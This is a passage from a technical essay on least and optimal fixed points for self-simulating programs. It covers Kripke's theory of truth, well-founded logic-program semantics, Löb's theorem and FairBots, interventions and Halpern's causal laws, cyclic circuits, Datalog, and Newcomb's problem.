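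Walsh distinguishes intrinsic sentences from *inevitable* ones, which are true in some fixed point and false in none, or the reverse. Let τ be the truth-teller. The sentence "τ or not τ" is inevitable, because it is true whenever τ has a truth value. But it isn't intrinsic, because it is true in a fixed point only if τ is true or false there, and either value conflicts with other fixed points.

The same thing happens with programs. Let x be the self-copier, and let z be a program that runs x, waits for it to finish and returns C. The fixed points for (x, z) are (⊥, ⊥), (C, C) and (D, C). Every solution that gives z an action gives it C, but the optimal fixed point is (⊥, ⊥). So Manna and Shamir's rule also omits the information that z returns C if it returns anything. The rule must omit this for its result to be a solution, because z can't have a value unless x has one.

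Whether a sentence is intrinsic therefore depends on more than the values it can take by itself. The tautology-teller and "τ or not τ" can each be true or have no truth value, and neither can be false, yet only the tautology-teller is intrinsic. Walsh proves that no formula of a simple logic of "possibly" and "necessarily" defines the intrinsic sentences, although such formulas define the grounded, paradoxical and inevitable ones.

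*The Modal Logics of Kripke-Feferman Truth* (2020) notes that approaches to the liar that build on this construction often disagree about which fixed points to accept. That freedom is reasonable for a theory of truth. As Kripke pointed out, we could consistently use the word "true" in a way that gives the truth-teller a truth value, but we don't have to. A program's output doesn't depend on usage in this way. Once the code and the language are fixed, we can't make the self-copier return C by agreeing to say that it does.

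### Treating silence as "no"

A logic program is a list of clauses such as "q if not r", and the task is to work out which of its atoms, such as q and r, are true. Melvin Fitting's semantics uses a least fixed point in the information order. An atom becomes true once some clause for it has only true conditions, and false once every clause for it has a false condition. *A uniform approach to logic programming semantics* (Hitzler and Wendt, 2003) gives the example of a program with two clauses, "p if p" and "q if not r". In round 1, r becomes false because it has no clauses, and in round 2, q becomes true, but no round gives p a value.

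Fitting and Ben-Jacob, in *Stratified, Weak Stratified, and Three-valued Semantics*, explain the undefined value using ordinary programming languages. Their example is the test "P and Q", where P returns false and Q never returns. Many Pascal implementations also evaluate Q and never finish, while LISP stops at P and returns false. If the programmer swaps the two conditions, LISP never finishes either. In pure logic programming, the test is false in either order.

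The *well-founded semantics*, which Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf published in 1991, makes more atoms false. A set of atoms is *unfounded* if every clause for each of its members either has a condition already known to be false or requires a member of the set to be true. In each round, all atoms in the largest unfounded set become false. Given only "p if p", the set {p} is unfounded, so p is false. Given "p if q" and "q if p", both atoms are false, as *Abduction in Well-Founded Semantics and Generalized Stable Models* notes. Given only "p if not p", p stays undefined. The set {p} isn't unfounded, because the clause doesn't require p to be true and "not p" isn't already known to be false.

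*A Well-Founded Semantics for FOL-Programs* (2014) justifies making unfounded atoms false by the "persistent inability to derive" them. *Epistemic Foundation of Stable Model Semantics* connects this step to the closed-world assumption, which counts a statement as false if the available rules don't yield it. People apply the same assumption when a flight timetable lists no Sunday flight to Oslo and they assume there is none.

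For self-simulating programs, p can mean "the program returns C", and "p is false" can mean "the program returns D". The self-copier then returns D and the two FairBots defect, while the self-opposer stays undefined. The self-ignorer also stays undefined. Its clauses are "p if p" and "p if not p", and because "not p" isn't known to be false, {p} isn't unfounded. The optimal fixed point instead gives an action to the self-ignorer but not to the self-copier or the FairBots.

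These answers depend on which action we call "true". If p means "the program returns D" instead, the self-copier returns C and the FairBots cooperate. Fitting and Ben-Jacob's distinction between two orders explains this. The information order puts ⊥ below both true and false, while the truth order puts false below true. With only true and false available, "p if p" has two solutions, and false is the least in the truth order. The well-founded semantics takes the least solution, but nothing in the self-copier's code makes D the lower of the two actions.

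We can remove this bias by using one atom for each action. Let c mean "the program returns C" and d mean "the program returns D". The self-copier becomes "c if c" and "d if d", and the self-opposer becomes "c if d" and "d if c". The self-ignorer has "c if c" and "c if d", with no clause for d. In each case {c, d} is unfounded, so both atoms are false, and the same holds for all four atoms of the two FairBots. The program returns neither action, which is true of the machine (one that waits for every call) and is what the least fixed point represents by ⊥. So treating silence as "no" is correct for the question "does it return C?" The mistake comes from turning that "no" into D. (Interventions also make sense for logic programs, as replacements of the clauses for an atom.)

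A programmer can still build a system that makes the biased choice. *More fixpoints, denotationally!* (Breitner, 2023) analyses an extension of the programming language Haskell with a special type for recursive Booleans. In this extension, the definition x = id x, where id returns its input unchanged, gives False instead of looping. When the program evaluates x, the system collects the definition as a formula and solves it in the truth order.

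One mathematical drawback is that the operation that reads the value is monotone but not continuous. It gives ⊥ for id(⊥), id(id(⊥)) and every later stage, but False for the infinite formula that those stages approach. The system also has to detect the loop in memory. If x is instead a function that calls itself on its input, Breitner's mathematical definition still gives False, but the implementation never returns. The system inspects the equation and solves it, where ordinary Haskell would run it, so its answer doesn't show that the self-copier "really" returns D.

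### Replacing simulation with proof

Barasz and colleagues obtain cooperation between FairBots by changing the program. Their FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent returns C when playing against it, instead of running the opponent. It returns C if there is such a proof and D otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. If everything PA proves is true, this FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

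When the program plays a copy of itself, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look possible. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb determines which one occurs. It states that if PA proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "PA proves φ", then PA proves φ.

The standard proof uses quining to construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent in PA to "if PA proves ψ, then φ". Suppose ψ has a proof. Then PA also proves "if PA proves ψ, then φ". It proves "PA proves ψ" as well, since it can check the proof of ψ, so it proves φ. This reasoning can take place inside PA, so PA proves □ψ → □φ. By assumption, PA also proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So ψ has a proof, and by the first part of the argument, φ has one too.

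Now let A be "the first FairBot returns C" and B be "the second FairBot returns C". Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev and prove it as follows:

1. By the code of the two programs, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. So PA proves (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. From steps 2 and 3, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
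5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A and B.

Both searches succeed, so both FairBots cooperate. An actual program would examine only proofs up to some length N, so it would always halt. Barasz and colleagues point out that a bounded version of Löb's theorem gives the same result if N is large enough. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues work with idealised agents that can consult an oracle about what is provable. They have also written a program that calculates how such agents act against each other.

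The new programs obey different equations from x = y, y = x, so this isn't an argument for choosing the both-C solution of that system. The first equation is now "x = C if PA proves that y = C, and x = D otherwise", and the second is the same with x and y exchanged. The right-hand side depends on what PA can prove about the opponent's code, so it isn't a function of the opponent's output.

One difference is that each of the new equations has only one solution, up to provable equivalence. Every sentence p satisfies p ↔ p. But if PA proves p ↔ □p, then PA also proves p, by Löb's theorem, so all sentences that satisfy this condition are equivalent in PA. Barasz and colleagues use a general theorem that the solution is unique in this sense if every occurrence of p on the right-hand side lies inside a □.

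The self-opposer makes the change of equation even clearer. Its proof-based version searches for a proof, of length at most N, that it returns C. It returns D if it finds one and C if it doesn't. If it found such a proof, it would return D, and the proof's conclusion would be false. So if PA proves only truths, the search fails and the program returns C, which isn't a solution of x = opp(x).

Exchanging C and D in the proof-based FairBot's code gives a program that returns D if it can prove that its opponent returns D, and C otherwise. The same five steps then show that two copies defect. The corresponding simulating programs both reduce to x = y, y = x, so that equation can't account for the difference. Barasz and colleagues attribute FairBot's cooperation to its positive criterion for action, which makes C the action that requires a proof. With a counter, the FairBots ended up with the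 action that the programmer wrote in the base case. Here the action written for a failed search is D, and they end up with C because the search succeeds. (Reflective oracles, which can answer some questions about programs at random, change the equation in another way.)

### The grounds for each choice

In the well-founded column below, p means "the program returns C". Kripke's minimal fixed point corresponds to the column for the least fixed point, and his largest intrinsic fixed point corresponds to the column for the optimal one.

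| Example | Least | Optimal | Well-founded | Proof-based version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copier | ⊥ | ⊥ | D | C |
| Self-opposer | ⊥ | ⊥ | undefined | C |
| Two FairBots | both ⊥ | both ⊥ | both D | both C |
| Self-ignorer | ⊥ | C | undefined | C |

If F describes how the machine evaluates the code, the least fixed point is the only one that has a value exactly where the machine returns one, so it is the right choice for predicting what the machine will do. A machine that simplifies "if A then B else B" to B, or that solves Boolean loops, needs a different F.

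The optimal fixed point preserves a useful fact that the value ⊥ leaves out, which is that the self-ignorer can't return D. However, "it returns C if it returns anything" is a weaker claim than "it returns C", and assigning the program the value C hides the difference. An analyst could instead record both that the run never ends and that D is impossible. This would also cover a case where the optimal fixed point doesn't help, the program z, which waits for the self-copier and then returns C.

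The least and optimal fixed points both avoid an arbitrary choice between C and D because they treat the two actions alike. The well-founded semantics treats them alike only if each action has its own atom, and then it agrees with the least fixed point on these programs.

A decision theorist might propose breaking ties by payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, each FairBot's owner gets $2 under both-C and $1 under both-D, so preferring both-C wouldn't be arbitrary. The rule works less well if the two owners rank the solutions differently. Barasz and colleagues face a similar problem with their own programs. The natural analogues of those programs turn other games into coordination or bargaining games, but don't help resolve them. Preferring a solution also doesn't make the programs return it. Two simulating FairBots still run forever, and owners who want the $2 have to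 submit different code.

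## How does an intervention change the least fixed point?

An intervention gives a looping program an output, which a preference among solutions does not. Loops among the other equations remain, so the altered system may still have no solution in which every value is an action, or it may have several, but it always has exactly one least fixed point.

The system has n variables x₁, …, xₙ with values in flat domains, which may contain payoffs or numbers as well as actions. Each variable has an equation xᵢ = Fᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ), where Fᵢ is monotone. The intervention do(A = a) replaces the function for A with one that returns a on every input. A constant function is monotone, so the altered system is still monotone. It is also continuous, because a chain of n-tuples over flat domains can rise at most n times. By Kleene's theorem, the altered system therefore has a least fixed point. This point is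 unique, because two least fixed points would each lie below the other and so be equal.

Round 1 gives A the value a, and the construction finishes within n rounds, as it does for any finite system of this kind. The same argument applies to interventions on several variables at once.

The two FairBots have the equations x = y and y = x. Under the intervention do(x = C), iteration starts at (⊥, ⊥), moves to (C, ⊥) and ends at the least fixed point (C, C). Under do(x = D), it ends at (D, D) in the same way. So "if the first FairBot returned C, the second would return C" comes out true, although neither returns anything when they run without an intervention.

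Least fixed points have an advantage over ordinary solutions when an intervention makes a program's loop run. Let a = C, and let x be a program that returns C if a is C, and otherwise runs itself and returns the opposite action. The only solution for (a, x) is then (C, C). After do(a = D), the second equation becomes x = opp(x), which no action satisfies. Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, counts "if a were D, x would be C" as true when x is C in every solution of the altered system. Since there are no solutions, this statement and "if a were D, x would be D" are both trivially true. The least fixed point of the altered system is (D, ⊥), which makes both statements false. (Halpern doesn't let a variable appear in its own equation, so the loop would need a second variable, x′ = x.)

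### Setting an undefined variable

Suppose A was undefined in the original least fixed point p, and let q be the least fixed point after do(A = a). Then p ⊑ q, so every variable that had a value in p keeps it, and the intervention may also give values to other variables that had none.

We can prove this by comparing the two constructions round by round. Both start with ⊥ everywhere. Suppose that after some number of rounds the original values lie at or below the altered ones. Every variable other than A has the same equation in both systems, and its inputs are at least as defined in the altered system, so by monotonicity its output in the next round is too. A is ⊥ in every round of the original construction, because it ends as ⊥ and values never disappear, and ⊥ ⊑ a. The relation therefore holds after every round, so p ⊑ q. On a flat domain, only C itself is at or above C, so a variable that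 was C in p is still C in q.

The proof assumes only that A's original value lies at or below a, so it also works if A already had the value a. If A had some other value, there is no such guarantee, as the last three rows of the table show. In the last two rows, x is the program that loops unless a is C.

| Equations | Before | Intervention | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = y, y = x | (x, y) = (⊥, ⊥) | do(x = D) | (D, D) | y gains a value |
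| x = y, y = C | (x, y) = (C, C) | do(y = D) | (D, D) | x changes its value |
| a = C, x depends on a | (a, x) = (C, C) | do(a = D) | (D, ⊥) | x loses its value |
| a = D, x depends on a | (a, x) = (D, ⊥) | do(a = C) | (C, C) | x gains a value |

If an agent's own output is ⊥, any values it has already worked out for the other variables stay the same under each action it considers, so it can reuse them. If the agent instead returns C, those values may not hold when it considers what would happen if it returned D.

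### Composition

Halpern studies which general laws hold for statements about interventions. Under one of them, *composition*, if setting X = x makes Y equal to y, then also setting Y = y changes nothing.

This law holds for least fixed points. Let p be the least fixed point after do(X = x), with Y = y in p, and let q be the least fixed point after do(X = x, Y = y). Since p satisfies the new equation Y = y and all the others, it is a fixed point of the system with both interventions, so q ⊑ p. Conversely, Y's value in p is y, and therefore at or below y, so the previous proof gives p ⊑ q. Therefore p = q.

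A reasoner may thus treat the consequences of a supposition as further suppositions, without fear of altering the answer. (Composition can fail for machines that overwrite their variables as they run.)

### Reversibility

Under Halpern's *reversibility* law, if setting W = w makes Y equal to y, and setting Y = y makes W equal to w, then Y already equals y when neither variable is set. Other interventions may be in force throughout. The law holds in every model whose equations have exactly one solution after every intervention.

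Reversibility fails for least fixed points, as the two FairBots show. With Y = W and W = Y, setting W = C makes Y equal to C, and setting Y = C makes W equal to C. But with no intervention, both are ⊥. Halpern uses the same pair of equations, with values 0 and 1, as an example of a model with two solutions.

The trouble arises because Halpern's proof of the law relies on each system having only one solution. Let v₁ be the solution after do(W = w), and v₂ the solution after do(Y = y). Both also solve the system in which W and Y are both set, and that system has only one solution, so v₁ = v₂. This shared solution satisfies the original equation for Y, which do(W = w) left in place, and the original equation for W, which do(Y = y) left in place. It also satisfies all the remaining equations, so it solves the original system. Since the original system has only one solution, Y = y in that solution.

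With least fixed points, every step but the last still holds. Composition implies that v₁ and v₂ are equal, and their common value v is a fixed point of the original system, but v need not be the least one. For the FairBots, v is (C, C), which lies above the least fixed point (⊥, ⊥).

Mutual support does imply a weaker law, that without any intervention Y and W either both have the expected values or are both undefined. The original least fixed point lies at or below v, so Y is either y or ⊥, and W is either w or ⊥. If Y is y, then by composition do(Y = y) changes nothing, so W is w. By the same argument, if W is w, then Y is y. Halpern also gives a version of reversibility for models with any number of solutions, under which *some* solution of the original system contains the expected values. That is true here, since (C, C) is a solution.

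The FairBots have two solutions among the actions, but the failure can also occur when there is only one, as another of Halpern's examples shows. Let X = Y and Y = −X, where both range over −1, 0 and 1. The only solution is X = Y = 0, and there is still exactly one solution after setting either variable, so reversibility holds in Halpern's sense. If we add ⊥, the rounds never leave (⊥, ⊥), because negating ⊥ gives ⊥. Yet setting either variable to 0 makes the other 0. A program for X that runs a program for Y, which in turn runs the program for X and negates the result, will run forever without returning 0, the only consistent answer.

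Halpern suggests that equations like these may summarise a process in time, where each variable depends on earlier values and solutions are the points where the values stop changing. If X and Y both start at 1, repeatedly updating them together takes them from (1, 1) to (1, −1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and back to (1, 1). The process settles at 0 only if both variables start there.

An ordinary model with unique solutions must obey reversibility, so it cannot reproduce the counterfactuals of the two FairBots, even if it treats ⊥ as just another value. This seems to me the most important difference between the two frameworks, because reversibility would let a reasoner infer "both cooperate" from "each would cooperate if the other did".

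### Interventions inside a recursive program

The examples so far have finitely many variables. A recursive program can create a new copy of its variables at every call, and an intervention then has to say which copies it affects. John Wentworth's forum post *Writing Causal Models Like We Write Programs* describes a made-up language in which a causal model can call other models, or altered copies of itself. Its model of the factorial has four fields:

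- *n* is 4.
- *base_result* is 1.
- *recurse_result* is the *result* field of a copy of the model in which n is one lower.
- *result* is *base_result* if n is 0, and n × *recurse_result* otherwise.

The operator do() makes a copy of a model with some fields overridden. Without an override, the result is 24. With do(n = −1), the result depends on the result at −2, which depends on the result at −3, and so on. No copy has n = 0, so the result is ⊥. The intervention turns a program that halts into one that doesn't, which is possible because n already had a different value.

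We can repair this with a second intervention. If we set n = −1 and also *recurse_result* = 5, the 5 acts as a base case, and the model returns −1 × 5 = −5 without calling a copy. Since *recurse_result* was undefined after the first intervention, setting it could only give values to undefined variables, not change existing values. But the result depends entirely on the number we chose, just as the result for the FairBots with a counter depended on the programmer's choice.

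Every copy has its own four fields, so the system is infinite and no fixed number of rounds can compute all of it. The proofs above still work if we compare least upper bounds instead of final rounds. As with the earlier factorial, the base case takes effect only if the language skips unused work. Wentworth's language is therefore lazy, which means it computes a field only when the field's value is needed.

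Overriding *base_result* with 2 only in the outermost copy leaves the answer at 24, because the inner copies come from the original model. *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021) defines a do operator that rebinds a variable everywhere, including in the stored definitions of other variables. If we write the factorial so that every call reads one shared variable for the base result, using this operator to set that variable to 2 gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 48.

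Their language is lazy too, for a different reason. Suppose that x is 0 and y is defined as x. A language that computed y at once would store 0, and a later do(x → 1) would come too late to affect it. (Tavares and colleagues also use the symbol ⊥, but for random samples that a program rejects.)

An intervention that reaches every copy can cause an infinite loop. If we override n with 4 in all copies of Wentworth's model, no copy has n = 0, and the result is ⊥. This doesn't violate composition, even though n was already 4 in the outermost copy, because the inner copies had 3, 2, 1 and 0. Choosing whether to override one copy or all of them resembles choosing whether to replace one call to agent() or both in the twins' Prisoner's Dilemma. With self-simulating programs, this choice can determine whether the counterfactual has a value.

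### Loops in circuits

Hardware engineers use the same mathematics to decide whether a circuit with a loop is safe to build. A circuit is *combinational* if its outputs depend only on its present inputs, and *sequential* if they also depend on past inputs. Malik (1993) points out in *Analysis of cyclic combinational circuits* that a circuit needs feedback to be sequential, but some circuits with feedback are still combinational. These often occur in bus structures, the shared wiring that carries data between parts of a chip.

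The analysis gives each wire the value 0, 1 or unknown. Engineers usually write unknown as X, and it plays the role of ⊥. The gates follow Kleene's strong three-valued logic, so a 0 input makes an AND gate output 0 and a 1 input makes an OR gate output 1, even if the other input is unknown. Engineers call these *controlling* values. The analysis starts with every internal wire unknown and applies the gates until nothing changes. According to *An Efficient Algorithm for the Analysis of Cyclic Circuits* (Neiroukh, Edwards and Song, 2006), Malik showed that combinational behaviour in a cyclic circuit corresponds to a least fixed point of this process.

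Their smallest example has two inputs, a and b, and two gates in a loop. Its behaviour matches the equations M = a AND N and N = b OR M:

| a | b | Rounds for (M, N) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (⊥, ⊥), (0, ⊥), (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (⊥, ⊥), (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (⊥, ⊥), (⊥, ⊥) |
| 1 | 1 | (⊥, ⊥), (⊥, 1), (1, 1) |

Setting a = 0 breaks the loop at the AND gate, and setting b = 1 breaks it at the OR gate. With a = 1 and b = 0, neither gate has a controlling input, and the equations reduce to M = N and N = M, the same equations as for the two FairBots.

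Neiroukh and colleagues search for all the combinations of inputs that break a circuit's loops. One circuit with seven inputs has four minimal combinations, the smallest of which is a = 0 alone. Setting b = 0 fixes the output of one gate, but the next gate, an OR, still depends on its other input. Adding either c = 0 or d = 1 fixes that input too. The search relies on a theorem by Edwards that once some inputs have made a circuit combinational, setting more inputs can't undo this. The result above about undefined variables explains why, since an unset input is ⊥.

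Equations can have exactly one solution in 0 and 1 without three-valued evaluation reaching it. In the circuit x = x OR NOT x, which has the same equation as the tautology-teller, x = 1 is the only such solution, but evaluation never leaves ⊥.

The physical circuit can indeed misbehave. Suppose that the direct wire from the output back to the OR gate takes two units of time, the inverter takes one, and the OR gate takes none. Then

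x(t) = x(t − 2) OR NOT x(t − 1).

If x has been 0 until now, its next values are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. If we swap the two delays, x rises to 1 and stays there. So the equation's only solution predicts the circuit's behaviour for only some delays.

If three-valued evaluation gives a wire a value, the wire settles whatever the delays are. A gate that gets its value in round k needs only the values from earlier rounds. If no gate, including its wires, takes longer than d, the output of a gate that gets its value in round k settles by time k × d, regardless of what the rest of the circuit does. The converse is harder. *Efficient Analysis of Cyclic Definitions* (Namjoshi and Kurshan, 1999) cites a theorem by Thomas Shiple that the circuits in which every wire gets a value are exactly those that behave well electrically for every assignment of delays. However, this match depends on the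 delay model. It is exact if gates can pass on arbitrarily short pulses, but not for the *inertial* gates in Shiple's version, which can absorb them.

⊥ is a weaker claim about a circuit than about a program. It means that the wire isn't guaranteed to settle, though it may still settle if the delays happen to be right.

Namjoshi and Kurshan extend the method to variables with any finite set of values, and note that updating the equations one at a time, in any order, leads to the same least fixed point. They also repair the test that counts solutions. The least fixed point has no ⊥ exactly when no fixed point does, because every other fixed point is at least as defined as the least one. So an engineer can look for any solution that contains ⊥, instead of running the rounds for each input. The circuit x = x OR NOT x fails this test because x = ⊥ is a solution.

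### Changing the facts in a database

Circuit designers choose inputs that avoid undefined values, while Thapa (2026), in *Causal Resolution of Undefined Answers in Datalog with Negation*, starts from an undefined answer and asks which changes would make it true or false. Datalog is a database query language with rules like those of a logic program, and Thapa uses the well-founded semantics to classify each answer as true, false or undefined. Thapa writes u for undefined and ⊥ for false, so using words instead of symbols avoids confusion here. The interventions are narrower than do(A = a) because they only insert or delete facts in the database and leave every rule in place.

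One of Thapa's examples is a policy for approving applications. An eligible application is approved unless the system blocks it. The system blocks a high-risk application unless someone has cleared it, and an audit clears an application unless the system has blocked it. For an eligible, high-risk application with an audit, "blocked" and "cleared" each depend on the absence of the other, so both are undefined, and so is "approved". Inserting a separate clearance or deleting the high-risk label makes "approved" true. Inserting a violation, deleting the audit or deleting the eligibility makes it false.

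Every input fact is either present or absent, so changing one always contradicts an existing value and can make a true or false answer become undefined. For example, if someone has inserted the clearance, deleting it changes "approved" from true to undefined. The same deletion changes it from true to false only if someone deletes the audit first. Thapa calls such a preparatory set of changes a *contingency*. It must leave the current answer unchanged but make the change in question decisive. If the smallest contingency has k changes, the fact's *responsibility* for the transition is 1/(1 + k). The clearance therefore has responsibility 1 for the change from true to undefined and 1/2 for the change from true to false.

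Thapa proves that every query of this kind translates into a game whose single rule is that a position is winning if it has a move to a position that isn't winning. Two players take turns moving along the arrows of a graph. A player who can't move loses, and a game that goes on forever is a draw. The statement "the player to move at s can force a win" is true if that player can force a win, false if the opponent can, and undefined if neither can. The translation gives each changeable fact its own move, so the number of changes needed stays the same.

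This game closely matches the equations in the earlier examples. A position with no moves is a base case, and a position whose only move leads back to itself is the self-opposer. Every loop in the game's rule passes through negation, so the well-founded semantics gives the same values as the least fixed point in the information order.

In Thapa's small example, the only move from s leads to a, and the only move from a leads back to s. Play never ends, and both positions are draws. Three changes at s are possible:

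- Adding a move from s to a position with no moves makes s winning, because the opponent is then stuck.
- Deleting the move from s to a makes s losing, because the player to move there is stuck.
- Adding a move from s to a position that loops to itself leaves s a draw.

The first change has the same effect as setting "s is winning" to true, and the second as setting it to false. So Thapa can imitate an intervention on a position's value by changing only the moves.

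A further theorem shows that when adding or deleting one move resolves a draw, every position that becomes winning or losing has a path back to the start of the changed move, and the positions along this path alternate between newly winning and newly losing. In the example, adding the winning move at s also makes position a losing, because the only move from a now gives the opponent a winning position.

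Similarly, in any system of monotone equations, an intervention on an undefined variable can't resolve a loop that doesn't depend on that variable. Suppose A was undefined and do(A = a) gives another variable V a value it previously lacked. If the values V's inputs had one round earlier were all in the original least fixed point, then by monotonicity V would have had its value there too. So at least one input gained its value in an earlier round, and following such inputs back eventually leads to A.

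Checking a proposed set of changes takes only the usual rounds, but finding a small set that works is harder. Thapa proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether at most k changes can resolve an undefined answer, even in games where each position has at most two moves out and three moves in. No polynomial-time method exists for this unless P = NP. The corresponding problem for contingencies is NP-complete for each of the six transitions between true, false and undefined. Counting the smallest contingencies is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

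The proof turns the problem of finding a smallest vertex cover, which is NP-hard, into a game. A *vertex cover* of a network is a set of points that touches every line. The game's starting position has a move to a position for each line, and each line's position has moves to the positions of its two endpoints. Each endpoint's position has one removable move, to a position that loops to itself. At first, every position is a draw. Removing an endpoint's move makes its position losing, which makes the position of every line that touches it winning. The starting position becomes losing exactly when all the line positions are winning, so the smallest number of removals that resolves the game equals the size of a smallest vertex cover.

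An agent that only wants to compare C with D need not face this difficulty, because both interventions are given. The difficulty arises if the agent also wants to know the smallest change it would have to make elsewhere to get a defined answer.

Thapa also identifies a tractable case. Suppose that a database contains the facts a, b, c and d, and that the answer is undefined while the database contains both members of {a, b}, {b, c} or {c, d}, and false otherwise. Deleting b and c makes the answer false. A single deletion can't, because {a, b} and {c, d} have no member in common. More generally, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest set of changes that makes the answer definite when three conditions hold: only one definite answer is reachable, each set of facts that keeps the answer undefined forms a connected piece of the same tree, and changes elsewhere never create new sets of this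 kind.

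## What happens when an agent faces a predictor that simulates it?

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box B alone or both B and a transparent box A that holds $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if it expects the agent to take only B, and otherwise leaves B empty. The usual versions leave the predictor's method mostly unspecified. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* discusses one in which the predictor is a psychologist who might rely on the subject's genes, childhood or answers to Rorschach tests. If the agent is instead a program and the predictor runs its code, an agent that reasons about the prediction may have to run itself.

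Slepnev's post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* writes the problem as a program world() that calls agent() twice. In this adaptation, 1 means "take only box B" and 2 means "take both boxes":

```
def world():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0   # the predictor's call
    if agent() == 1:                         # the physical act
        return box_b
    else:
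        return box_a + box_b
```

The payoff depends on the results of both calls:

| | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Act 2 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For each action, the agent's code calculates what world() would return if an intervention set the agent's choice to that action. It then returns the action with the higher payoff. The result depends on which of the two calls to the agent the intervention replaces.

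### Replacing every call

Suppose first that the intervention replaces both calls. If 1 replaces them, the predictor fills box B, the agent takes it, and world() returns $1,000,000. If 2 replaces them, box B is empty and world() returns $1,000. Neither calculation contains a call to agent(), so both finish, and the agent returns 1.

When world() then runs without intervention, the predictor's simulation repeats the same two short calculations and also returns 1. So Box B contains the million, and the agent gets the payoff it had calculated for one-boxing.

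The intervention is the base case. For the FairBots with a counter, the base value chosen by the programmer determined the outcome. This agent instead tries each action as the base value and chooses between them by comparing the payoffs.

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes the same device. Timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, also intervenes on the output of the agent's algorithm. The formula for the best choice refers to the computation that is evaluating it, but that computation doesn't have to call itself, because the intervention assumes an output instead of computing one.

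### Replacing only the act

Causal decision theory intervenes only on the physical act, which here means replacing the second call to agent() and keeping the first. To find the payoff of action 1, the agent then has to run the predictor, which runs the whole agent, which starts by finding the payoff of action 1. This recursion never ends, so the agent never considers action 2.

Let x be the agent's output, and let pay(p, a) be the payoff for prediction p and act a. The equations are

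u₁ = pay(x, 1), u₂ = pay(x, 2), x = choose(u₁, u₂),

where choose returns the action with the higher payoff and is strict, so it waits for both numbers. Both payoffs include the contents of box B, so both are ⊥ when x is. The rounds start with ⊥ for all three variables and stay there.

Even though the intervention has fixed the act, the answer to "what would the agent get if it took one box?" is still ⊥. The unlimited computing power that Barnett grants an ideal agent doesn't help, because no number of steps completes the calculation. The real game also stalls, because the predictor never finishes running the agent and so never gets to fill the box.

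To find every solution, we can try each value of x and see what the comparison gives back:

| Assumed x | u₁ | u₂ | choose(u₁, u₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | 2 |
| 2 | $0 | $1,000 | 2 |

The first and last columns agree only for ⊥ and 2, so these are the solutions. Two-boxing is the only total solution. The table has the same pattern as the self-ignorer, which gives a fixed action whatever its simulation returns, but only after the simulation finishes. Manna and Shamir's optimal fixed point would therefore be 2.

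A predictor that doesn't simulate the agent can reach this solution. Suppose the predictor is a program whose only line is "return 2". The agent runs it, finds that one box yields $0 and both yield $1,000, and takes both, so the prediction is correct. If the line is "return 1", the agent finds payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and again takes both boxes, so the prediction is wrong. A predictor can therefore halt and be right about this agent, provided it makes its prediction without running the agent's code.

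### A comparison that notices dominance

Action 2 pays $1,000 more than action 1 in each column of the payoff table, so the agent shouldn't need to know the prediction. Decision theorists say that action 2 *dominates* action 1. The strict comparison can't detect this dominance because it needs both numbers fully computed before it can return a result.

Making the choose function less strict would not be enough. If choose(⊥, ⊥) were 2, then choose, which must be monotone, would have to return 2 for every pair of payoffs, including $1,000,000 for action 1 against $1,000 for action 2. An agent using this function would take both boxes even when the intervention replaces every call.

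The comparison needs more than the two payoffs. Suppose it receives the two rows of the table, which give each action's payoff as a function of the prediction. It checks whether one row is higher than the other for prediction 1 and again for prediction 2. If the same row is higher both times, it returns that row's action. This takes four runs of world(), each with constants in place of both calls, so none of them runs the agent. The agent's output is now 2 even if x is ⊥, so the least fixed point is x = 2, and the construction reaches it in one round.

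So the result is undefined only when cutting the act alone is combined with a comparison that waits for the predictor. The dominance check is also closer to the first method than it may appear, since both replace the predictor's call with constants. Replacing every call compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, the two cells in which prediction and act agree. The dominance check compares cells in the same column, so it allows for a simulation that acts differently from the agent.

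Yudkowsky later discussed a version in which the predictor copies a person called Andy and simulates the copy. A causal decision theorist then has to imagine the copy and the original choosing differently. As in the twins' Prisoner's Dilemma, two of the four cells describe situations that can't occur. The check still gives a causal decision theorist the recommended action, because it uses only the difference between the rows.

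### A belief in place of a simulation

A causal decision theorist can also reply that the agent doesn't have to simulate the predictor. People choose between the boxes without simulating a psychologist's reasoning. They only need an opinion about what the psychologist did. In Barnett's account of causal decision theory, the agent considers each possible value of the things that don't depend on its act, including the prediction, and weights each value by its prior beliefs.

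Let q be the agent's probability that the prediction was 1. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000q dollars on average, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. The agent's code now uses q where it used to call the predictor, so the belief is the base case of the recursion. The simulated run and the physical run both halt and return 2.

This reply seems right, though limited. A causal agent doesn't have to loop in Newcomb's problem, and the undefined payoff comes from one particular way of programming it.

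The agent's expectations can still be badly wrong. With q = 0.6, it expects $601,000 from taking both boxes. But the predictor has run its code and left box B empty, so it gets $1,000. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* makes this complaint about a two-boxer who estimates the contents of box B from a base rate. (Barnett has a different complaint. Causal decision theory ignores simulations whose choices mirror the agent's own, and Barnett proposes a version based on policies that takes them into account.)

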